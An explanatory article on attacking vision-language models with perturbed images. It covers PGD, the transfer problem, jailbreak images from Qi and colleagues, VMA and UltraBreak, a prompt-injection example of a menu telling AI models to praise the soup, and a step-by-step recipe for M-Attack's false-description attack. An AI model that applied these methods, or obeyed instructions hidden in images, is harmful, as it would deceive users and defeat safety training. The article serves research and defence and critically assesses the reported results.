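# Attacks on vision-language models through altered images, hard-to-read documents and induced hallucination

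## What is a vision-language model, and what counts as attacking one?

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts both images and text and answers in text. People use these models to describe photographs, read receipts and contracts, interpret charts and operate software from screenshots. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all accept images, as do many models whose weights anyone can download. An attack on a vision-language model is an input designed to make the model misreport what a picture shows, answer a request it would normally refuse, or follow instructions from someone other than its user. These models also make mistakes about pictures when there is no attacker, so a wrong answer alone is not evidence of an attack.

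### From a photograph to a row of vectors

The standard design joins three networks: an image encoder, which turns a picture into vectors; a small connector or "projector", which translates those vectors into the format the language model uses; and the language model itself. *Hawkeye* (2026), a recent system for reading illegible text, still uses this design. The makers of the big commercial models don't publish their architectures, so we can reasonably guess that those models use it too, but this is undocumented.

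*NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025), the technical report on an open NVIDIA model, gives enough numbers to trace one picture through the model. Suppose the picture is a photograph of 1,000 by 1,500 pixels. The software stretches it slightly, to 1,024 by 1,536, so that both sides are multiples of 512, and cuts it into six tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. It divides each tile into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, giving 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches per tile. The image encoder turns every patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the patch. A compression step then merges each block of two by two neighbouring embeddings into one, leaving 256 per tile and 1,536 in total. The connector maps each of these into the space in which the language model represents tokens, the words and pieces of words it works with. The language model then processes the visual and text tokens as one sequence and generates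 its answer from both.

A tile of *H* by *W* pixels with patches of *P* by *P* pixels and a merging step of *D* by *D* gives *N* = *HW* / (*D*²*P*²) visual tokens. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) gives this formula and describes the merging as an information bottleneck accepted to save computation. The encoder also processes each tile separately, so patches on opposite sides of a tile border do not influence each other until the language model combines them. *AMALIA-VL* (2026), an open model for European Portuguese, compensates by adding a shrunken copy of the whole image alongside the tiles.

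Models differ in how much image detail they keep. According to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), the older open model LLaVA-1.5 pads every image to a square, resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels and converts it into 576 visual tokens. InternVL3.5 compresses a 448 by 448 pixel image into 256 tokens, but it can also split a large image into several views of that size.

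### CLIP, the encoder that many models share

Developers rarely build the image encoder from scratch. The survey *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists CLIP, SigLIP and InternViT as the most popular choices. CLIP, the oldest of the three, matters most here because attackers use it too.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. They trained two encoders together, one for images and one for text, to match each image in a batch with its own text and each text with its own image. At each training step, the encoders produced an embedding for every image and every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs. The system then compared all images with all texts by cosine similarity, a measure of how nearly two vectors point in the same direction.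 Training raised the similarity of the 32,768 true pairs and lowered that of the more than one billion false pairings.

The team first tried to make a network predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly. Matching whole captions to images was much more efficient. It also produced a space in which a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" lie close together, so CLIP can classify pictures into categories it never had labels for. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, CLIP equalled the accuracy of an older network, ResNet-50, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples ResNet-50 was trained on. Radford and colleagues also found that CLIP had learned to read some text inside images, although this was never a separate training task.

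Two properties of CLIP make it useful to an attacker. OpenAI published its weights, so anyone can compute exactly how changing a pixel moves the embedding. The embedding also represents the picture's meaning rather than its individual pixel colours, so moving it far enough effectively changes what the picture is of, at least for the encoder. In the names of CLIP variants such as ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, the last number is the patch size in pixels. ViT-B/32 divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 49 patches, and ViT-B/16 divides it into 196.

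### The two routes of a PDF, and where detail goes missing

A PDF usually stores machine-readable text, which software can extract and pass to a model. Software can also render each page as an image, which goes through the image encoder like any photograph. OpenAI's *File inputs*, Anthropic's *PDF support* and Google's *Document understanding* all describe supplying current models with both the extracted text and an image of each page.

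Some exceptions are easy to miss. When a developer uses Claude through the Converse interface of Amazon's Bedrock service with citations switched off, the interface sends only extracted text. Anthropic says a three-page PDF uses about 1,000 tokens this way, compared with about 7,000 when the page images are included. OpenAI's models receive only the text of a Word file or slide deck, without its embedded pictures, but they also receive page images if the same document is saved as a PDF. A scan with no stored text is the opposite case, because all its content is in the page image. The stored text and the page image can also differ, since a PDF can store words that its pages do not visibly show. Testers therefore learn little about attacks through page images by testing extracted text, or vice versa.

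When a document is sent as an image, fine print can disappear before the image reaches the model. Anthropic's *Vision* explains that Claude processes an image in patches of 28 by 28 pixels, one visual token each, and that every model limits both the number of tokens and the length of the longer side. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of an A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch, which measures 1,075 by 1,520 pixels and would need 39 × 55 = 2,145 visual tokens. Standard-tier Claude models allow 1,568, so the service shrinks the page to 924 by 1,307 pixels, removing about a quarter of its pixels. Claude 4.7 and later models allow 4,784 tokens and would take the same scan at full size. For PDFs, however, Anthropic renders the pages on its own servers, at dimensions the user does not control.

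OpenAI lets developers choose the level of detail at which a model processes an image. For GPT-6 Astra, the "low" setting fits an image into 512 by 512 pixels, which would leave the A4 scan with roughly a ninth of its pixels, while the default keeps the original size unless the image is enormous. The same setting can mean something different on another model. On GPT-5.4, "low" permits images up to 2,048 pixels long. For the page images of a PDF, OpenAI applies "high" by default from GPT-5.6 onwards and "low" on earlier models. Switching models can therefore change the resolution at which an application reads its documents, even if the application's own code stays the same.

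According to Google's *Media resolution*, Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 use 1,120 visual tokens for an ordinary image by default but only 560 for a PDF page, which developers can lower to 280 or raise to 1,120. Google advises that reading quality on standard documents rarely improves beyond 560. That may well be right for clean pages, but it may not apply to pages that someone has deliberately made hard to read.

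Merging patches inside the model removes more detail. The total loss can be severe in older open models. Shrinking an A4 page to fit LLaVA-1.5's 336-pixel input leaves about 29 pixels per inch, so a line of ten-point type is about four pixels high. Any text extracted from the file is unaffected by this loss.

### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

The most heavily studied attacks add a perturbation, a small change to the pixel values of an ordinary picture. If *x* is the original image and *δ* is the perturbation, the model receives *x* + *δ*. In an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for any *δ* that makes the answer wrong. In a targeted attack, the attacker looks for a *δ* that brings the answer as close as possible to one they have picked, which is harder and more useful.

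Without a limit on the change, the attacker could simply paste in a different photograph, so researchers set a perturbation budget, written ε. The usual rule is ‖*δ*‖∞ ≤ ε, which means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. Colour images store a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) uses a typical budget of 16 steps on that scale, or ε = 16/255 when the scale runs from 0 to 1. A value of 120 may therefore end up anywhere between 104 and 136. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, and the attacker may change all of them at once. The budget limits the size of the change but does not guarantee that nobody will notice it, and it does not apply to attacks that simply put readable words in a picture.

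How an attacker finds a good perturbation depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show whether to raise or lower each pixel value to get closer to the goal. This is a realistic assumption for open models but not for closed ones, although white-box results still give a rough upper bound on how badly a model can fail.

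An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read answers. One option is to query the target repeatedly with slightly different images and estimate the gradient from the replies. Li, Zhao and colleagues point out in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) that this is expensive, and it also leaves a long trail of odd requests on the provider's servers. The alternative is a transfer attack, which needs no contact with the target until the altered image is ready. The attacker builds the image on surrogate models, which are open models whose gradients are available, and then sends it to the closed target in the hope that it works there too. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) set out this approach early on, with CLIP as an example of a surrogate and GPT-4 as an example of a target.

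*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) adds a grey-box case between white-box and black-box, in which the attacker knows one component of a closed product, such as an open image encoder. Of the 65 peer-reviewed works on attacks and weaknesses it tabulates, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box, 4 grey-box and 9 a mixture. Fifty-eight of the 65 involve images or video.

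### Four outcomes that people confuse

Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a dog so slightly that it still looks like a dog, but a model asked what the picture shows describes a bowl of fruit. The user's question was innocent and the model broke no rule, but it gave a false description chosen by the attacker. M-Attack, a method developed by Li and colleagues, has produced such descriptions from commercial models.

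A jailbreak is a different kind of failure, because the model may understand the picture correctly. Anthropic states that Claude refuses to name people in images. If a user arranged a photograph of a famous footballer and a question so that Claude named him anyway, that would be a fairly harmless jailbreak. The attacker is normally the user, who wants the answer. Bypassing a filter in front of the model is slightly different. OpenAI's system, for instance, blocks CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs, when they are submitted, so the model itself never has to refuse them.

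The victim of an injected instruction is the user. For example, someone photographs a restaurant menu and asks a model to translate it. The restaurant has written in small print at the bottom that AI assistants should recommend the soup, so the model adds warm praise for the soup to its translation. The model has read the menu correctly, but it has mistaken a sentence in the user's material for an order from the user. A filter for harmful content would not catch this, because praising soup violates no policy.

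A model can hallucinate without an attacker. A user uploads a blurred receipt with an unreadable total, and the model reports a total of 14.50. Anthropic warns that Claude may hallucinate on low-quality, rotated or very small images, and OpenAI warns that its models may produce incorrect descriptions. In the fruit bowl example, the attacker put the fruit into the pixels in a form the encoder picks up, whereas nothing on the receipt corresponds to 14.50. An attacker can still provoke hallucination, for example by choosing or making the blur, which makes it harder to separate hallucination from attack. Jain and colleagues class both provoked hallucinations and false descriptions as attacks on integrity, and they acknowledge that real attacks often combine aims, as when an attacker uses a perturbation to weaken a model's refusals.

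Papers on all four report a percentage, and most call it the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that meet the study's own criterion of success. These criteria have little in common. For false descriptions, researchers testing the frequency-domain attack had the target model caption both the altered picture and the picture whose content it was supposed to report. GPT-4o then scored how similar the two captions were, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success. The researchers also used the keyword matching rate (KMR), the share of images for which the answer contains at least a set fraction of the target picture's keywords. Li and colleagues had introduced KMR to rely less on judgement. In jailbreak studies, an attempt succeeds if the model gives real help with a forbidden request, and the rate depends on which requests the researchers picked and how many tries they allowed for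 each. An injected instruction succeeds if the model carries it out, which will happen more often when the instruction is to praise soup than when it is to send an email.

Even for a single outcome, the reported success rate can depend heavily on the threshold for success. Li and colleagues reported success rates above 90% for M-Attack on GPT-4o. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports 22.4% for M-Attack on GPT-4o when success requires a similarity of 0.8. The mean similarity in that test was 0.54, which would pass a threshold of 0.5 but not 0.8. The experiments may also differ in other ways, so the stricter threshold may not explain the whole gap.

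Hallucination rates are also hard to interpret because models hallucinate even without an attack. If a model invents totals on 20% of blurred receipts, measuring the effect of the blur requires knowing how often it invents totals on sharp ones.

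## Why are images easier to search for attacks than text?

White-box access gives an attacker gradients for both images and text, but they are much more useful for images. Pixel values can be changed in small steps, so the attacker can nudge a pixel in the direction that helps the attack, recompute the gradient and repeat. The gradient also shows which way to move a token's embedding, but there is usually no other token at the place it leads to, so the attacker has to replace the whole token. This is a large change, and the gradient is only accurate close to the current input, so it is a rough guide to which replacement will work. Text attacks typically use it to shortlist replacements, then run the model on each to see which helps most.

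### One step of projected gradient descent

The standard way to follow the gradient on an image is projected gradient descent (PGD). Suppose *q* is the user's question and *y* is the answer the attacker wants. Starting from the original image, the attacker repeats this step:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = Π[ *x*ₖ + α · sign( ∇ₓ *P*(*y* | *x*ₖ, *q*) ) ]

Here *x*ₖ is the image after *k* steps, and *P*(*y* | *x*ₖ, *q*) is the probability that the model answers *y* when it receives that image and the question. The gradient ∇ₓ contains one number for every pixel value, which is positive if raising that value makes *y* more likely and negative if lowering it does. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus, so every value moves by the same amount α, the step size. The projection Π then moves any value that has left the perturbation budget, or the 0 to 255 scale, back to the nearest permitted value. (The word "descent"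 comes from the usual way of writing the goal, as lowering a loss such as −log *P*, which gives the same steps.)

With ε = 16 and a step size of 1, a pixel value that starts at 120 rises to 121, then 122, and so on up to the limit of 136, if the gradient is positive every time. Each step changes all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image, and computing the gradient takes only one forward and one backward pass through the model.

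### A large search space is not enough

At ε = 16, each of those 150,528 values can take up to 33 settings, from 16 below its original value to 16 above. That gives up to 33^150,528 different images, a number with 228,579 digits. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) make a similar comparison in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, but with no limit on how far each value can change. An image takes up 32 tokens in the open model MiniGPT-4, and there are about 10^362,507 possible images of that size. A dictionary of 10,000 words allows only 10^128 texts of 32 words.

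These numbers don't prove that images are more vulnerable than text. Nobody could try every possible image or all 10^128 texts. A model that ignored its image input would have just as many possible images, but none would work as an attack. To compare the two, we need to know how many candidates succeed and how easily a search can find them.

The number of values matters once the attacker has a gradient, because many tiny effects can add up. Suppose that changing any one value by one step shifts the log-probability of the attacker's answer by 0.0001, up or down. If the attacker moves all the values by 16 steps in random directions, most of the effects cancel and the typical net shift is about 0.6, which less than doubles the probability. If the attacker instead uses the gradient to move every value in the direction that raises the log-probability, the shifts add up to about 240. Real models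 are not this linear, so the actual gain would be much smaller, but the example shows why a directed change can succeed where random noise of the same size has little effect.

### The white-box experiments of 2023

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, compared the two kinds of search on models that are now several generations old. The goal was to make a chatbot produce a particular toxic phrase. For text, they used two existing attacks, ARCA and GBDA, each of which could change up to 30 tokens. The attacks succeeded at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, a chatbot whose fine-tuning discouraged toxic output. ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, which had no safety training.

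The 8% could mean that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were bad at searching. To find out which, the team built test cases on GPT-2 by brute force, trying up to a million short token sequences to find ones that made the model produce an unlikely next token. Each test case therefore had at least one known solution. ARCA solved 11.1% of them and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens to work with, ARCA solved only 30.6%. When these attacks failed, it was therefore very weak evidence that a model was safe.

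Carlini and colleagues used PGD on images to attack three open systems, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter. They started from random noise, set no meaningful limit on the perturbation and allowed up to 500 steps. They optimised only for the opening of the answer, because a model that begins with harmful text tends to continue with it. The attack succeeded in every case. The changes were still small, and LLaVA needed the smallest. They call LLaVA ten times more vulnerable than the others, but the average distortions they report differ by a factor of about three to four and a half.

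Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would also work, since the image attacks had already shown that some embeddings make the language model misbehave. An attack called GCG supported this within weeks. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that GCG found strings of text that jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. Part of the gap that Carlini and colleagues measured was therefore due to the weakness of the text attacks available in early 2023.

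Qi and colleagues wanted one image that would weaken refusals in general. They collected 66 derogatory sentences and ran 5,000 steps of PGD to find an image that made MiniGPT-4 as likely as possible to produce those sentences. They paired the image with 40 harmful instructions, sampled ten answers to each and checked the answers by hand. For comparison, they optimised 32 tokens of text on the same sentences for the same number of steps, which took about 12 times as much computation.

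| Harmful answers from MiniGPT-4 (%) | Ordinary image | Altered image, ε = 16 | Altered image, no limit | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity groups | 26.2 | 61.5 | 78.5 | 58.5 |
| Disinformation | 48.9 | 58.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| Violence and crime | 50.1 | 80.0 | 84.0 | 24.0 |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 26.7 |

The violence result is the most surprising, because the 66 sentences contained no instructions for crimes. Qi and colleagues compare the method to prompt tuning, in which developers adapt a frozen model to a task by optimising its input on a few examples. On this view, the derogatory sentences are examples of generally harmful behaviour, and the image adapts the model to that behaviour. This seems plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. MiniGPT-4 was also an easy target, since it already gave harmful answers about half the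 time in two of the four categories.

The comparison between image and text attacks is closer when changes to the image are limited. The optimised text beat the ε = 16 image on disinformation and slightly outperformed it on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts that tend to elicit toxic continuations, with 54.8% toxic outputs against 53.6%. However, the text had no limit on how strange it could look, whereas the image still had to resemble a panda. Qi and colleagues say they have no theoretical guarantee that image attacks are easier to find, and that better text optimisation might narrow the gap.

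### Choosing the whole answer

The 2023 attacks forced a few words or made harmful answers more likely. In *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (NeurIPS 2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues claim control over every token of the output. Their Vision-language model Manipulation Attack (VMA) uses white-box access to maximise the probability of a complete sentence chosen in advance. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, so the sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A complete sentence is a harder target than a single label, and plain PGD failed at it in the team's test on LLaVA.

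VMA makes two changes to PGD. It uses Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, so that one unrepresentative gradient has less influence. It also removes the projection by writing each pixel value as

*x* = *l* + σ(*z*) · (*u* − *l*)

where *l* and *u* are the lowest and highest values the budget allows, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The attacker optimises *z*, which can take any value, and the image always stays within the budget. In a test on the open model Phi-3, success rose from 71% without either change to 96% with both, and the average number of steps fell from 104 to 26.

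In the main test, the team combined five prompts, ten images and ten target sentences on each of four open models, LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL. Success rates ranged from 78% to 100% across models and prompts, with a reported average of 90.25%. The published rows for Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL are identical for four of the five prompts, which may be a copying error. Without one of those rows, the average would still be around 90%.

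Wang and colleagues used the same method for other goals by changing the target text. With each pixel value changed by at most 4 steps, VMA made all four models deny that a clearly visible object was in the picture at least 98.97% of the time. It also suppressed the token that ends an answer, which made models run on to 10,000 tokens in over 70% of attempts and would be expensive for anyone paying for the computation. On the jailbreak test AdvBench, Qwen2-VL's jailbreak rate rose from 1.73% to 99.23%. That result calls for some caution because GPT-4o judged whether a response "tried to answer" the request, and one of the paper's examples of a jailbroken answer is just an offer to help.

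Control over every token also has limits. Wang and colleagues report that the attack gets harder as the target sentence gets longer, and that the images transfer poorly to models with a different architecture. These results suggest that someone with the weights of one of these open models can usually make it output a short sentence of their choice. The results don't show comparable control over a closed product.

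### The proof behind the attack does not hold

Wang and colleagues also argue theoretically that images are more vulnerable than text. They start from an experiment in which random noise in the image changed the model's output probabilities more than replacing words with synonyms did. But synonyms are chosen to preserve a sentence's meaning, and there is no common scale for comparing an amount of noise with a word change. More noise or cruder word changes could give a different result.

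The formal argument compares certified radii. A certified radius is a distance within which no change to the input can alter the model's next token, provided the model's output is averaged over many randomly perturbed copies of the input. Let *p*_A be the probability of the most likely token under this random noise and *p*_B the probability of the runner-up. The radius for images is

*R*_image = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

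where σ now stands for the amount of noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. For synonym replacement, with a noise parameter ω, the radius is the larger of (1/2ω) · log(*p*_A/*p*_B) and −(1/ω) · log(1 − *p*_A + *p*_B). The claim is that the image radius is always smaller.

The proof, in an appendix to the preprint of *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2025), fails on a counterexample. If *p*_A = 0.6 and *p*_B = 0.4, which the proof allows, and σ and ω are both 1, the image radius is 0.253. The two expressions for text give 0.203 and 0.223, so the text radius is 0.223, which is smaller than the image radius. With *p*_A = 0.9 and *p*_B = 0.1, the image radius is smaller, as claimed (1.28 against 1.61), but doubling σ reverses the order. The ranking depends on how much noise one assumes for each kind of input, and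 there is no natural way to equate an amount of pixel noise with an amount of word replacement. This dependence is missing from the proof partly because the proof lets *p*_A approach 1 and *p*_B approach 0, although it has just restricted them to 0.6–0.9 and 0.1–0.4.

A later step is also invalid. The proof assumes that the encoder is Lipschitz continuous, which means that the embedding changes by at most some constant *L* times the change in the pixels. This is only an upper limit, so it doesn't support the proof's next claim, that the embedding generally changes more than the pixels do. For example, an encoder that halved every change would satisfy the assumption with *L* = 1.

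Even a correct proof wouldn't establish the paper's claim, because a certified radius is only a guaranteed minimum, and a smaller one doesn't mean that an attack exists just outside it. The problems with the proof don't affect VMA's measured success rates, but the paper has no matched text attack to compare them with, so Qi and colleagues' comparison is better evidence that images are easier to search.

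### Why an image that works on one model often fails on another

An attacker who uses white-box access to optimise 150,528 values can exploit peculiarities of that model that other models may not share. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that attack images transferred unevenly between models. An image made for MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic outputs from InstructBLIP, which uses the same language model, from 34.2% to 57.5%. On LLaVA, which used a different language model, the share rose only from 9.2% to 17.9%, compared with 52.3% for an image made for LLaVA itself. These are the best results from several images for each pair of models.

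*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, a much larger study, covers more than 40 models and reports that images which jailbroke one model on many requests rarely worked on another. Transfer partly succeeded between models that started from identical weights and then received additional training, but it failed between models trained in one stage and models trained in two. The paper suggests that the way a model feeds image information into its language model is critical. It also suggests that images may have too many degrees of freedom, which would make transfer harder even though it makes white-box search easy. By contrast, GCG's text strings did transfer to closed models, so text was more vulnerable than images to transferred attacks.

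This problem mainly concerns jailbreaks. M-Attack, which aims for a false description, transfers to closed models by matching embeddings instead of a fixed answer.

### UltraBreak, an attempt to make the images transfer

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, try to fix the overfitting by restricting the image while allowing more freedom in the answer. At each step, their method, UltraBreak, rotates the image by up to 15 degrees, changes its size by up to 20% and places it at a random position on a blank background, so a pattern that depends on exact pixel positions won't work. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels also makes the image smoother. The resulting pattern has shapes that look like text, which Cui and colleagues think many models recognise because they have all learned to read. UltraBreak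 doesn't limit how far the image can differ from an ordinary photograph, so its images are not hidden the way M-Attack's are.

Earlier attacks rewarded one exact sequence of tokens. UltraBreak instead averages the embeddings of the surrogate's possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and rewards similarity to a mixture of the tokens still to come in the target answer. A different word with a similar meaning is therefore partly rewarded. Cui and colleagues plotted the loss around their images and found that it changed more smoothly this way, which makes the search less likely to get stuck.

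One image made on a single surrogate, Qwen2-VL-7B, was tested on five other open models. On 315 held-out requests from SafeBench, the average success rate was 71.05%, compared with 40.57% without an attack. On AdvBench it was 52.19%, compared with 5.96%. Removing the constraints on the image raised success on the surrogate from 81.59% to 89.84% but lowered the average on four other models from 71.83% to 51.99%, which supports the overfitting explanation quite well.

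Part of UltraBreak's gain comes from added text that tells the model how to begin its answer. Cui and colleagues measured the effect of this text alone on the same four models. On SafeBench, the average compliance rate stayed at about 41%, the same as without an attack. On AdvBench, the text raised the average from about 6% to 25.48%, and adding the image raised it to 57.64%. Nearly all of the text's effect came from LLaVA-1.6, which complied with 91.15% of the AdvBench requests when it received the text without the image. Someone who tested only that model could easily credit the image with jailbreaks that the text achieves alone.

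Results on closed models were weaker. The attack's success rate averaged 32.26% across GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, up from 20% without an attack, on a set that left out the most harmful requests. On GPT-5, the rate rose from 24% to 26%, and on Claude Sonnet 4.5 it fell from 30% to 20%. All the percentages for these two models are even, which would fit a test of 50 requests, so the increase on GPT-5 may come from a single answer. Cui and colleagues blame the weaker results on the size difference between their surrogate and the closed models. In their tests on open models, larger surrogates generally produced images that transferred better, but the team lacked the computing power to try one close to the size of GPT-5.

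## How does M-Attack make a model describe something that is not in the picture?

M-Attack, which Li and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, only has to change how the model encodes the image, whereas a jailbreak image like UltraBreak's has to influence how the language model answers. The attacker picks a source image and a target image, then changes the source until several open image encoders give it an embedding close to the target's. This search doesn't use a language model. The attacker hopes that the encoder in the closed model under attack will respond to the same patterns, and that its language model will describe whatever the encoder passes on.

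### Earlier versions of the same bet

In AttackVLM, the method from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, the attacker starts from a sentence and alters a picture until a model describes what the sentence says instead of what the picture shows. In one example, the open model BLIP-2 captioned a picture of an avocado-shaped armchair as a pencil drawing of a sports car. The attacker can push the picture's embedding towards the embedding of the sentence, or have an image generator draw what the sentence describes and push towards the embedding of that drawing.

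Matching the sentence gave much higher similarity scores on the surrogate than matching the drawing, but the resulting pictures transferred worse. With CLIP ViT-B/32, the altered pictures' average similarity to their sentences was 0.57 when the attacker matched the sentences and 0.30 when the attacker matched the drawings. On MiniGPT-4, the similarity between the model's answers and the attacker's sentences was 0.417 for unaltered pictures, 0.443 after matching the sentence and 0.522 after matching the drawing. AttackVLM's developers suspect overfitting, and their numbers fit that explanation. The generated drawings showed what the sentences described but scored only 0.31 on the surrogate, so a picture that scores 0.57 has probably exploited a quirk of that surrogate. Later methods, including M-Attack, match images to images.

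AttackVLM's attacks still transferred unevenly. On LLaVA, matching the drawing raised the similarity only from 0.388 to 0.400. Querying the target model directly raised it further, to 0.542, but took about 800 queries per picture.

Another way to reduce overfitting is to use several surrogates at once. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, compare this to training a model, with the surrogates as training examples and the closed target as the test. Each surrogate *i* has its own best altered image, *p*ᵢ. Near *p*ᵢ, the loss is roughly its minimum plus

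½ (*x* − *p*ᵢ)ᵀ *H*ᵢ (*x* − *p*ᵢ)

where *x* is the current image and the matrix *H*ᵢ describes how sharply the loss curves. This extra term is small if *x* lies close to every *p*ᵢ and the loss around it is fairly flat. An image with both properties should also do well on models the attacker has never seen. Their Common Weakness Attack (CWA) briefly steps the wrong way and computes the next gradient from there, which favours flat regions. It also updates the image on each surrogate in turn, which favours changes that help on all of them.

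SSA-CWA combines this method with transformations of the image's frequency spectrum. In *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) made Google's chatbot Bard give wrong descriptions 22% of the time, Bing Chat 26% and Baidu's ERNIE Bot 86%. Their results page, *Attack Bard* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2023), also lists 45% for GPT-4's image input and 0% for Bard without an attack. These rates count any wrong description, so they don't show that the attacker could choose what the model said.

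Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *AnyAttack*, trained a network that takes the CLIP embedding of a target image and outputs a perturbation, which is a pattern of noise. They added this noise to unrelated photographs and trained the network to make CLIP's embedding of the result resemble the target's. They used LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million image-text pairs, and then fine-tuned the network with additional surrogates. The trained network can make a perturbation for any target without a new search. But it never receives the source image, so it adds the same noise to every source image for a given target. That may be why Li and colleagues find AnyAttack's images template-like and easy to notice.

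With a budget of ε = 16, AnyAttack succeeded on 31% of 100 images with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 38% with GPT-4o mini. Zhang and colleagues asked the model whether a text was highly relevant, partially relevant or irrelevant to the image, and counted the first two answers as successes. Rating a text as partially relevant is easier than producing a false description unprompted. But AttackVLM scored only 0% to 2% on the same test, so the models rarely rated a text as relevant by chance.

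### What went wrong with those images

Li and colleagues examined cases in which AttackVLM, SSA-CWA and AnyAttack failed on newer commercial models. Some of the models' answers were vague, using words like "blurry" or "abstract". GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each gave vague answers for 13% of the failed AnyAttack images, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so for 76%. For SSA-CWA, the figures were 21%, 29% and 75%. Li and colleagues give an overall figure of around 20%, which fits GPT-4o and Claude much better than Gemini. They conclude that the models detected something unusual but couldn't identify what it was meant to be.

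They also found that the values in the failed perturbations were spread almost uniformly over the permitted range, and took this as a sign that the perturbations lacked structure and detail. The distribution of values alone is weak evidence, because shuffling the pixel changes to random positions would destroy any pattern but leave the distribution the same. Their heat maps, which show where in the image the changes accumulate, are more direct evidence. The changes cover the picture fairly evenly when the attacker matches whole images, and concentrate towards the middle when the attacker matches parts.

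Li and colleagues proposed that an image needs recognisable details of the target, concentrated in particular regions, to fool a model that was not used to create it.

### One picture, three hundred steps

Suppose the source is a photograph of a sailing boat, 224 by 224 pixels, and the target is a photograph of a child eating cake. The attacker wants a picture that still looks like the boat to a person but that a model describes as the child with the cake. Ideally, the attacker would search for the smallest perturbation that produces exactly this description, but that would require access to the closed model. M-Attack instead maximises

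(1/3) · Σⱼ cos( *f*ⱼ(*C*(*x* + *δ*)), *f*ⱼ(*C*′(*t*)) ), subject to ‖*δ*‖∞ ≤ ε

Here *x* is the boat, *t* is the child with the cake and *δ* is the perturbation. *C* and *C*′ are random crops, and *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ are the image encoders of three CLIP models. The function cos is cosine similarity, the dot product of two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths.

The perturbation starts at zero, and each step goes as follows:

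1. The software cuts a random rectangle out of the current boat picture, covering between 50% and 100% of its area, and enlarges it to the original size. This crop might contain the sail and some sky.
2. It does the same with the target. This crop might contain the child's face and half the cake. (Using the whole target image works about as well.)
3. Each encoder turns both crops into embeddings, and the software averages the three cosine similarities.
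4. The software updates the boat crop as in projected gradient descent, with a step size of α = 1 and a budget of ε = 16, to raise this average.

The next step uses new crops, and the process stops after 300 steps.

After 300 steps, a person still sees the boat on the water, with a faint texture over the image. If the attack works, the closed model describes a child at a table with a slice of cake.

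The three encoders, ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-g-14, differ in patch size. In Li and colleagues' pictures of the perturbations, the encoders with small patches produce fine detail, while ViT-B/32 better preserves the overall structure.

### Why the best match makes the worst attack

Cropping makes the optimisation harder, and the final images match the target less well. Li and colleagues compared M-Attack with a version that matches the whole source image to the whole target image at every step. The whole-image version matched the target most closely on the surrogates but had the lowest success rate on the commercial models.

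An embedding from CLIP ViT-B/32 has 512 numbers, while the attacker can adjust 150,528 pixel values, so an enormous number of different perturbations can bring the boat's embedding close to the target's. Most of them probably exploit quirks of that particular encoder, and matching whole images does not favour the few that a different encoder would also represent as a child and a cake. AttackVLM had the same problem when it matched the sentence, and so did UltraBreak without its constraints on the image.

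Like UltraBreak's random rotations and placements, random crops rule out many of these shortcuts by disrupting patterns that depend on exact pixel positions. The sail has to suggest the target in a crop without the hull, and the hull has to suggest it in a crop without the top of the sail. Recognisable details in each region can do this more easily than a faint pattern spread across the whole picture.

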